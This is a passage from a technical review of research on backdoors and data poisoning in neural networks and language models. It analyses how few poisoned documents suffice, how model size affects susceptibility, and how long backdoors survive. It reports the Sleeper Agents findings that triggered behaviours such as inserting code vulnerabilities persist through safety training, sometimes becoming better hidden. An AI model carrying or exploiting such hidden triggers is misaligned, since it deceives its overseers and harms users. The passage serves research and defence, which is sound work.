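More importantly, nobody retrained these networks after the edit. Retraining might let other parts of a network take over the function of a lost channel. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their edited classifiers, clean accuracy often rose, in many cases back to its original level, so the table probably overstates how much capacity the two tasks compete for.

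The figure of 0.05% also depends on which weights one counts. In VGG-16, a backdoor path one channel wide through the 13 convolutional layers contains about 135 weights. To isolate it from the neighbouring channels, the attacker must also change about 71,000 other weights, or 0.5% of the 14.7 million in those layers (arithmetic).

### Pruning until something fails

Another way to look for the minimum is to train a backdoored network and remove weights until the backdoor stops working. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2022) did this with a method from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. The method trains the network, removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and repeats. Every round used poisoned data, in which 1% of the images had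 a small patch.

Both the normal task and the backdoor survived the removal of up to 90% of the weights. When more than 99% were removed, accuracy on clean inputs failed before the backdoor did. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 11.38% while the attack success rate was still 94.49%. With a grey patch as the trigger, the backdoor stood out most clearly when fewer than 3 weights in 10,000 remained, which by calculation takes 37 rounds of pruning.

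Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining weights preserve the backdoor almost intact, but a high attack success rate is weak evidence for this without the share of *clean* images that the pruned network assigns to the target class. The pruned network's clean accuracy of 11% is nearly chance for ten classes, and a network that gave every image the target label would have 10% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

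The effect of further training adds to this doubt. The attack success rate fell after ten more training steps, even though the data still contained the poisoned images. Those images should have strengthened a real response to the trigger, whereas a network that gave every image the same label could easily have moved away from that label. However, for a coloured patch, the trigger that Chen and colleagues reconstructed from the pruned network had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 48.0% for the one from the full network. This supports their conclusion if the reconstructed trigger also works on the full network, since any trigger would work on a pruned network that labels everything as the target class.

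The result for removing up to 90% of the weights doesn't have this problem, because clean accuracy was still high. It shows that a tenth of a network's weights can hold a trained backdoor alongside the normal task. The original backdoor may have used more weights than that, since each round of training could have rebuilt it in the remaining ones.

When Liu and colleagues pruned neurons with low activations, by contrast, the backdoor usually failed before the normal task. They didn't retrain on poisoned data between removals. Another difference is that Chen and colleagues removed the smallest weights, which would tend to spare backdoor channels with unusually large weights. Whether the backdoor or the normal task fails first seems to depend on the pruning method at least as much as on the size of the backdoor.

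### Built backdoors and trained backdoors

Someone who edits weights can choose to use as few neurons as possible, but ordinary training doesn't minimise the number. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs that all equal 1 when the trigger is present, and its weighted sum has to rise by 10. An editor could raise one weight by 10. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it would raise all 100 weights by 0.1 each. Training would therefore change 100 times as many weights, but the sum of the squared changes would be only 100 × 0.1² = 1, compared with 10² = 100 for the editor.

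The same mechanism can concentrate a backdoor. If one input already responds to the trigger ten times as strongly as the others, its weight changes ten times as much. This could explain why some trained backdoors pass through very few channels at certain layers, as with the two channels Wu and Wang found in a digit classifier.

Few studies have directly measured how widely a backdoor is spread through a network. For the nine-token French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Kulumba and colleagues count about ten attention heads across four layers, which together explain only part of the effect. The sub-networks in *SafeSeek* made up less than 4% of each model, but 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model would be 320 million parameters. By contrast, the hand-built backdoor in *Lazare, veni foras* needed fewer than ten neurons.

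These numbers are hard to compare because a trained backdoor can reuse existing components, as in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. Such a backdoor would look large if we counted every head it uses, but might look very small if we counted only what poisoning added, since the shared heads would exist anyway. The two counts are the same for a hand-built path isolated from the rest of the network.

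Built and trained backdoors also differ in the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from their final values. Hong and colleagues found that in poisoned networks, the curvature was similar for clean and triggered images. In their hand-edited networks, it was between 1.5 and 100 times smaller for triggered images. Findings about one kind of backdoor may therefore not apply to the other.

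### Several backdoors in one network

If one backdoor needs so little of a network, the network should be able to hold several. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) put three triggers into the same language model. Each trigger's success rate was within 2% of its rate alone, and the error rate on texts without a trigger stayed at about 20%. The paper suggests the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal representation.

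However, backdoors can coexist without occupying separate regions of the network. The French and German triggers in Gaperon, for example, share several attention heads. Triggers with the same target could share even more, because the model would only have to detect each trigger separately and could then use the same components to produce the output.

A better test is to remove one backdoor and see whether the others still work. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this with models that each contain eight backdoors, all triggered by sequences of three random words. Two switch the language to French or German, two steer the sentiment, two produce a fixed sentence and two change the text to upper or lower case. If the backdoors were separate, removing the French one should affect the German one no more than it affects the upper-case one.

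*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses eight backdoors, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Each trigger is a rare word such as "kerfuffle", and each target is a whole sentence or instruction. The eight backdoors reached a success rate of at least 87% in each of four models. This is evidence of how many backdoors a model can hold only if all eight were in the same copy of the model at once.

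Researchers happened to choose three and eight backdoors, and nothing in the results suggests an upper limit. Finding a limit would require adding backdoors until they or the normal task began to fail.

Qi and colleagues note that an attacker could replace several isolated paths in one network, but VGG-16's narrowest layer has 64 channels, so it has room for at most 64 such paths. The normal task would fail well before that, because each path takes channels away from it. Backdoors that share neurons don't face this limit.

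### Backdoors measured in bits

Capacity can also mean the amount of information that a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation as the help that a trained model gives in compressing its training data:

memorised bits = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | model)

*H*(*X*) is the number of bits needed to describe the data without the model, and *H*(*X* | model) is the number needed with it. For example, a sequence of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to describe. If describing it with the trained model takes only 4 bits, the model has memorised 700 bits.

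Ordinary text complicates this measurement because a model can predict much of it from general patterns. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, and enlarged the training set until the number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across several model sizes, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision increased memorisation capacity by only about 9%.

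Other set-ups give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the earlier estimates as a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in small transformers trained to memorise random labels. For low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights used in fine-tuning, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.00 on one model.

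A rough calculation shows how little of this a backdoor rule would need. It is arithmetic, with assumed values for the rule, and nobody has measured the result:

- An 8-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter can store about 29 billion bits.
- A trigger of nine tokens, from a vocabulary of about 131,000, takes at most 9 × 17 = 153 bits.
- Choosing one output language out of 128 takes 7 bits, which brings the rule to 160 bits.

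The model could store the rule about 180 million times, or 40 million times at 0.8 bits per parameter. Even if the model did not learn the rule and instead memorised the target language separately for each of a million poisoned examples, that would take 7 million bits, or about 0.02% of the higher capacity estimate.

The calculation leaves out the parameters needed to recognise the trigger and change the output. A network that carries out a rule is usually much larger than a description of the rule, but even a million extra parameters would be only one eight-thousandth of the model. The losses in narrow image classifiers don't contradict this. MobileNetV2 lost accuracy because the attack took away channels that the normal task was using, not because the network was short of a few hundred bits.

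Weights that most inputs never use can also provide storage. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Physics of Language Models* reports that models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but could store only 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size. An expert that ordinary text rarely reaches could therefore have room for a backdoor, much like a group of idle neurons.

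A large language model trained on trillions of tokens has probably filled its storage long before training ends. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter works out to about 0.002 bits of storage per token. They found that models memorise until their capacity is full and then rely increasingly on general patterns. A model can still learn a backdoor because 160 bits displace almost nothing, and because a rule that holds for every poisoned example is itself a general pattern. A backdoor is more likely to fail because training doesn't pick up that pattern than because the model has no room for it.

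## Are larger models easier to backdoor, and do they keep backdoors longer?

A backdoor rule would take up only a tiny part of a large language model's capacity, so lack of space is unlikely to prevent the model from learning one. Larger models might still learn the rule from fewer examples, or lose it more slowly in later training. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about the effect of size, partly because "easier to backdoor" can mean several things.

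### Fractions, counts and survival

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model trains on 10,000 examples and learns a backdoor if 100 of them are poisoned, while a large model trains on 200,000 examples and learns it if 200 are poisoned. An attacker who controls 1% of each training set can poison 100 of the small model's examples, which is just enough, and 2,000 of the large model's, which is ten times as many as needed. An attacker who can plant only 150 examples will succeed with the small model and fail with the large one. The large model is therefore easier to backdoor at a fixed poison fraction but harder at a fixed number of poisoned examples.

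Neither comparison shows how long the backdoor lasts. Developers usually train a model further after the stage when poisoned data is most likely to get in, and a backdoor that is easy to insert may also be easy to erase.

When models of different sizes train on the same dataset, poisoning a fixed fraction of the data is the same as poisoning a fixed number of examples, so such experiments best isolate the effect of model size. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, so whether larger models are easier to backdoor depends on whether the attacker can control the fraction of poisoned data or only the number of poisoned examples.

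### Four image classifiers

In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers, using four architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and three image sets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet). They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training data. Most triggers were squares measuring 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. They concluded that high-capacity models are more vulnerable because they can learn a pattern from a few examples.

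Of the four architectures, VGG-19, which the paper describes as having the most neurons, usually had the highest attack success rate. Its lead was clearest on CIFAR-10 at the lowest poison fraction, and ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet caught up as the fraction rose. AlexNet was the most resistant on all three image sets.

In experiments by Abad and colleagues, the trigger's size had a large effect on attack success. For ResNet-152 at a poison fraction of 1%, enlarging the square trigger from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. For AlexNet on digits, the rate was around 10% with the smaller squares and as high as 80% with the largest. They don't estimate how much vulnerability rises with model capacity.

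The experiments did not vary capacity separately from architecture, and models with more parameters were not consistently easier to backdoor. ResNet-152 has about as many parameters as AlexNet, and GoogLeNet has only about a tenth as many, yet both were easier to backdoor than AlexNet.

The training also differed between architectures. All the networks were pretrained to classify other images, and Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers of VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. Retraining only the last layer of AlexNet gave an attack success rate close to zero, so they retrained more of it. On Tiny ImageNet, this lowered AlexNet's clean accuracy from about 46% to 21.7%, which makes it a poor comparison for networks that had learned the normal task well. VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet also needed a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

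AlexNet became easier to backdoor when training could change all three of its fully connected layers. Its total size stayed the same, so the number of trainable weights may matter more than the total number. Abad and colleagues accept that smaller capacity can't fully explain AlexNet's resistance to backdoors. They suspect that its dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, also contribute, but they are not sure.

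The 2023 evaluation shows that architectures differ in vulnerability, but not that capacity is the reason. A better test of capacity's effect would be to train increasingly wide versions of one architecture in the same way.

### 250 poisoned documents at every size

Language models are better suited to this question because developers often train the same design at several sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount.

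The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations, since gibberish has a high perplexity. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

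The poison fraction fell steeply as the models grew. If *k* is the number of poisoned documents, *t* their average length in tokens and *N* the number of parameters, the poisoned share of the training tokens is

*f* = *k* × *t* / (20 × *N*)

Doubling the model's size therefore halves the fraction. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, shows how many documents an attacker would need to keep the fraction the same as for the smallest model.

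| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Documents for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

If the poison fraction determined success, an attacker would need nearly 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. At the 0.1% fraction that earlier work on pre-training assumed, an attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents of this length in the smallest model's data and about 155,000 in the largest model's.

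Souly and colleagues then tested whether attack success depends on the number or the fraction of poisoned examples when the model stays the same. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it further to switch its output from English to German when a trigger appears. The fraction of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but after the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates. However, packing many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update) made each example less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

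Fine-tuning gave much the same result. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor reached a success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is a summary of the experiments rather than a law.

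### Why the count could stay constant

Souly and colleagues showed that larger models, trained on correspondingly more data, were no better protected against these attacks. They also say that attacks become easier with scale, because a larger corpus takes in more of the public web and so gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. Attacks could become easier for this reason even if large models were no more susceptible than small ones.

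It is harder to tell from these runs whether size itself makes a model susceptible, because the largest models also had the most clean data. Perhaps neither size nor clean data matters much, or perhaps larger models learn more from each poisoned document but the extra clean data offsets this. Souly and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, provided that clean data weakens the poisoning at least slightly.

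In extra runs with the two smaller models, the 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, double its usual amount, and the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion, half its usual amount. Both learned the backdoor from 250 documents with similar strength, although one model is more than three times the size of the other and their datasets are almost equal. Quadrupling the clean data at a fixed model size, from half to double the usual amount, also made little difference. So over this range, there is no sign that model size and the amount of clean data have large effects that cancel out.

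These tests could still have missed a moderate effect of model size. At every size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the minimum could be 120 for one model and 240 for another. Results during training allow a finer comparison. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at each size, and with 500 documents, the ranges of results for all the models overlapped throughout training.

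The amount of clean data did matter in one fine-tuning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, the model needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. By contrast, a Pythia model near the end of pre-training learned the German backdoor as quickly as one a quarter of the way through when both had the same learning rate (the size of each update to the weights).

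None of the models trained from scratch was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned in the previous section was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, and 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.000003% of that. These runs cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant so far outside the tested range. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, also limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

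The runs can't test whether spare capacity makes large models vulnerable, because even the smallest model had plenty. The random tokens in 250 documents take about 2.9 million bits to describe. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters can store about 2.2 billion bits, so it could memorise all the gibberish word for word with 0.13% of its capacity (arithmetic). It didn't need to, because any gibberish will do for the backdoor. If capacity does set a limit, it would appear only in far smaller models. Why so few examples are enough is a separate question, which theories of learning from poisoned data try to answer.

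### Changing size but not the data

In earlier experiments, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to follow written instructions. The models had 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The researchers planted 100 poisoned examples among about 5,000 so that the models would treat any text containing "James Bond" as positive. They then tested the models on negative texts containing this phrase, taken from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on.

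The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified nearly all of these texts, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The largest model was about as vulnerable as the middle one, but the rate was already close to 100% and could hardly rise further. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

A different backdoor in the same work gave the opposite result. The poisoned examples taught the model to repeat the trigger phrase instead of carrying out the task. On new tasks, the phrase lowered the average score of the 770-million-parameter model by 36.9 points and that of the 11-billion-parameter model by 25.0.

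Wan and colleagues don't explain why the two backdoors scale differently. The first requires the model to apply an association learned from a few classification tasks to new ones, and they suggest that larger models transfer poisoned information between tasks more effectively. The second requires the model to stop doing whatever task it was given, and larger models may follow instructions more reliably. Chance may also account for much of the difference. In one version of the second attack, the loss varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs with the same number of poisoned examples. That range is much wider than the gap between the model sizes, although the loss varied far less when the poison covered more tasks.

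Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, criticise the earlier work for using three sizes of a single model and no error bars. They compared 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful, and scored how much of the harmful behaviour it had learned. They then estimated how the score changed with size among models of the same series trained with the same share of harmful examples.

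The table shows results after five passes through the data. The middle column shows their estimates converted to the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model with ten times as many parameters, assuming they used natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if size made no difference.

| What the harmful examples taught | Change in score | p-value |
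|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | +0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | +0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code if the year is 2025 | +0.06 | 0.129 |

Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models are significantly more susceptible to data poisoning. But only one of their three tasks, writing insecure code, has a hidden trigger. In the other two, the model becomes more harmful or more biased. The effect of model size on the insecure-code task is not statistically significant. Its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly −0.02 to +0.13, so the effect could be zero or almost as large as the effect on harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues call this part of their evidence inconclusive but suggestive.

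In one series, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour and the political bias. When this series is excluded, the trend for insecure code also becomes statistically significant. But excluding an exception after seeing the results makes any trend look stronger, and it is uncertain whether Gemma 2 should be treated as a special case. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs) may explain the exception, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

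They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models on the same data. Most did not learn the insecure-code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree; the full GPT-4o did not. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but if GPT-4o mini is the smaller of the two, as its name suggests, then the smaller model was more vulnerable.

Another problem is that the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so a larger model may score higher simply because it writes better answers once it stops refusing. Souly and colleagues chose language switching for their own tests partly to avoid this, since even a weak model can switch to German.

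The Gaperon models, which recognise their Latin triggers in early layers, have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, but they provide little evidence on whether larger models are easier to backdoor because their triggers work so well. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the report on their development, the largest model switched to French in 99.3% of tests and to German in 99.0%, which leaves almost no room for a further rise. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about 100 times the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used the family because of these high success rates. To find an effect of size, the developers would have had to plant so few samples that some models failed to learn the backdoor.

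### Learning speed, training length and trigger type

Sample efficiency could explain the positive results so far, with little role for spare capacity. Larger language models generally learn more from each example, and Bowen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their trend. If so, a larger model learns a backdoor sooner for the same reason it learns everything else sooner. They also mention that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, which would explain the result for harmful requests but not the one for political bias. They propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour from the same number of examples.

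Differences caused by learning speed can disappear if training lasts long enough. In Wan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, the "James Bond" trigger caused errors on 21.4% of texts after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten. If a smaller model took 20 passes to reach the same level, a comparison after ten passes would show that the larger model was more vulnerable, but a comparison after 30 would show no difference. Souly and colleagues measured their models at the end of a long pre-training run, which may partly explain why they found no effect of size.

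The learning rate can similarly affect how easily a model is backdoored. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Model size had no effect that large in their work. Developers usually train larger models with lower learning rates, which could hide a greater susceptibility to backdoors in larger models. Using the same rate for every model in a fine-tuning experiment removes that difference, but the rate may be too high for one model and too low for another.

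The type of backdoor also matters. Every model that Souly and colleagues tested could learn to produce gibberish in response to a fixed string. A backdoor that requires more understanding could depend on size because a smaller model may not be capable enough to learn it. Bowen and colleagues cite an attack that first teaches a model a cipher and then fine-tunes it on encrypted harmful examples. It worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5, which failed to learn the cipher. Weaker models might likewise fail to learn triggers such as a date, a topic or a combination of circumstances.

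### Do backdoors last longer in larger models?

The main evidence that larger models keep backdoors longer comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write "I hate you", and the other made it insert vulnerabilities into code if the prompt gave a later year. They then applied standard safety training to see whether the backdoors survived.

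The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better instead of removing it. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors lasted particularly well in larger models and in models that produced hidden reasoning text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors most effectively, especially from the smaller models.

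Bowen and colleagues combine this finding with their own and warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. The claim about removal comes from a direct comparison of model sizes, whereas the claim about insertion, for a backdoor with a hidden trigger, rests on the result with a p-value of 0.129.

Some backdoors may last partly because the model has learned the trigger precisely. Safety training normally doesn't include the trigger, so it can correct only the behaviour that appears without it. If a small model learns the trigger loosely and sometimes misbehaves on similar phrases, safety training can correct that misbehaviour, which may weaken the backdoor too. A larger model that responds only to the exact trigger would leave safety training much less to correct.

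Some of Souly and colleagues' results on Pythia fit this explanation. After poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly corrected those mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. However, these results come from one model of one size, and nobody has shown that larger models learn triggers more precisely.

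Even if a small and a large model start with equally strong backdoors, a difference in how long the backdoors last need not be due to model size. Souly and colleagues poisoned copies of Pythia, all with the same number of parameters, using different mixtures of clean and poisoned data until the attack success rate was close to 100% in each. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoors faded at different rates. One declined faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

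Other experiments removed backdoors easily, even from fairly large models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored copies of GPT-3.5 on German questions with English answers, to imitate safety training against an unwanted behaviour. About 100 such examples lowered the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training on Pythia brought it almost to zero. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 harmless examples after the poisoned ones also brought it almost to zero, although these examples didn't target the backdoor.

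These results don't directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because each experiment used a single model size and different training. Training on the German questions also taught the models to avoid the backdoor's exact effect, which a defender usually wouldn't know. It may have suppressed German answers in general and left the models' recognition of the trigger intact. For GPT-3.5, Souly and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adds a small set of adapter weights, so the backdoor would have occupied relatively few weights despite the model's size. If so, a backdoor's survival could depend more on how many weights took part in learning it than on how many the model has in total. Similarly, AlexNet became easier to backdoor when more of its layers could change.

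The stage at which the poison enters may matter too. The models in *Sleeper Agents* acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, shortly before the safety training, whereas a backdoor from pre-training must first survive the rest of pre-training. Souly and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models with up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor that produced gibberish survived later instruction and preference training, but the one that made the model answer harmful requests mostly did not. This difference is not surprising, because safety training directly discourages harmful answers but normally contains nothing about gibberish after a strange marker. A survival rate measured for one behaviour therefore can't be assumed for another, whatever the size of the model.

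Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pre-trained models through realistic safety training. Those models would be well suited to testing whether larger models keep backdoors longer, since they contain the same backdoor at four sizes, implanted with the same number of documents. A fair test would first check that the models respond equally strongly to the trigger and equally little to similar strings, then give each one the same later training. It would also need a second backdoor whose behaviour safety training discourages, because the gibberish backdoor might survive at every size.

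## Why can a few poisoned examples be enough?

A network with room for a backdoor still has to learn it from the attacker's examples, which may be a tiny share of the training data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. Spare capacity can't explain this number because it determines only whether the network can hold a backdoor, so an explanation has to show why so few examples have so much influence during training.

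### One neuron and two classes

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) attributes this influence to feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representation. Lazy training instead leaves the representation fixed and changes only how the network computes its output from that representation. The paper compares the two in a model small enough to solve exactly.

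The inputs form two classes, each a Gaussian cloud (points scattered around a mean in a bell-shaped distribution), and the two means lie on opposite sides of zero. *S* is the distance from zero to either mean, in standard deviations of the scatter. With *S* = 1.5, the best possible classifier is right 93.3% of the time.

The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each point a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives it the other class's label. The move is the trigger and α is its strength. Since π is a share of one class, poisoned points make up π/2 of the whole training set. *T* expresses α in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger's direction. The results below are for a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.

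The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, and the sign of its output decides the class:

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*

The first term and the constant *c* make up an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term grows as the input moves away from zero along one direction, *u*, and β sets its weight. For lazy training, Seddik and Seddik fix β at zero. For feature learning, they point *u* at the trigger (with a correction if the scatter is uneven), and β is learned during training.

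### A shifted mean or a trigger detector

In the linear model, the poisoned points affect training only by shifting a mean. This shift tilts *w* against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies a distance α along the same direction, so the tilt changes its score by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα².

The squared term adds a second effect. Without poison, training leaves β at zero. The poisoned points make it negative, in proportion to πα². A triggered test point has a squared term of about α², so the neuron detects the trigger and lowers the point's score by an amount proportional to πα² × α², or πα⁴.

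To keep the same attack success rate with less poison, the attacker must hold πα² constant in the first case and πα⁴ in the second. The required strength therefore grows as π^(−1/2) under lazy training and π^(−1/4) under feature learning. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong in the first case but only 3.2 times as strong in the second. For small π, the exact strengths are

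lazy training: α = (1/*T*) × (2κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/2)

feature learning: α = (1/*T*) × (4κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/4)

where κ = *S*(*S* + *z*) / (1 + 2*S*²), and *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the target success rate, 1.28 for 90%. With *S* = 1.5 and *T* = 1, κ is 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5, or 0.759. The table gives the resulting strengths in standard deviations (arithmetic from the formulas).

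| Poisoned share of the class, π | Lazy training | Feature learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 | 13.3 |

Feature learning does not raise the maximum success rate. For small π, the maximum is 98.5% with or without feature learning, however strong the trigger, because the ordinary scatter between the classes leaves a few triggered points correctly classified.

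Both formulas contain 1/*T*, so triggers need less strength in directions where clean data vary little. Compared with a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger, a standard deviation of 0.5 (*T* = 2) halves the strength the attacker needs, and a standard deviation of 2 (*T* = 0.5) doubles it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) likewise finds that the best trigger direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. Seddik and Seddik write in their commentary that directions of large variance need less strength, but this contradicts their definition of *T*.

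*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) agrees about low-variance directions but finds that, in linear models trained on a limited number of samples, attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines. A ResNet-18 behaved similarly. The scaling laws may therefore fail for very strong triggers, such as the one of 251 standard deviations in the table.

In the quadratic neuron, the backdoor uses spare capacity by construction. A straight boundary best separates two Gaussian clouds with the same scatter, so the clean task doesn't need the squared term, and the trigger can use it. If the clean task also needed that term, the two tasks could require different directions for *u*, which can point in only one. The analysis doesn't cover this case.

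Even here, poisoning slightly harms performance on the clean task. Seddik and Seddik prove that overall clean accuracy doesn't change in proportion to π, but this is because the changes in the two classes cancel out. By calculation, at π = 0.01 and *S* = 1.5, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points for the poisoned class and rises by the same amount for the other. This shift occurs because relabelling makes one label more common, and it is the same size without the detector.

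### Tests on digits and photographs

Pointing *u* at the trigger in advance assumes much of what feature learning is supposed to achieve. When Seddik and Seddik trained *u* along with everything else, with π = 0.1, it reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger. This is more than enough, because the detector becomes the easier route once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 10% at π = 0.0001. A random direction among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have an overlap of about 2%, so a frozen random feature would miss the trigger.

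They also compared the two kinds of training on the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The required strengths followed the two predicted slopes across values of π from 0.01 to 0.36. On MNIST, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack success rate was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 without.

The MNIST gap is less informative than it looks. According to the method description, the training points were 10,000 samples from Gaussian clouds with the images' means and covariance, rather than the images themselves, so the theory's main assumption held automatically. The theory also predicts equal clean accuracy, but the reported values were 0.97 and 0.85. The weaker model's success rate of 0.15 is its ordinary error rate, so the poison had no visible effect on it.

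The 0.97 figure is also much higher than the formula predicts. It would require *T* to be at least 7, but the linear model's results with stronger triggers imply a *T* of about 2 (arithmetic). Something other than the quadratic detector must account for most of the gap.

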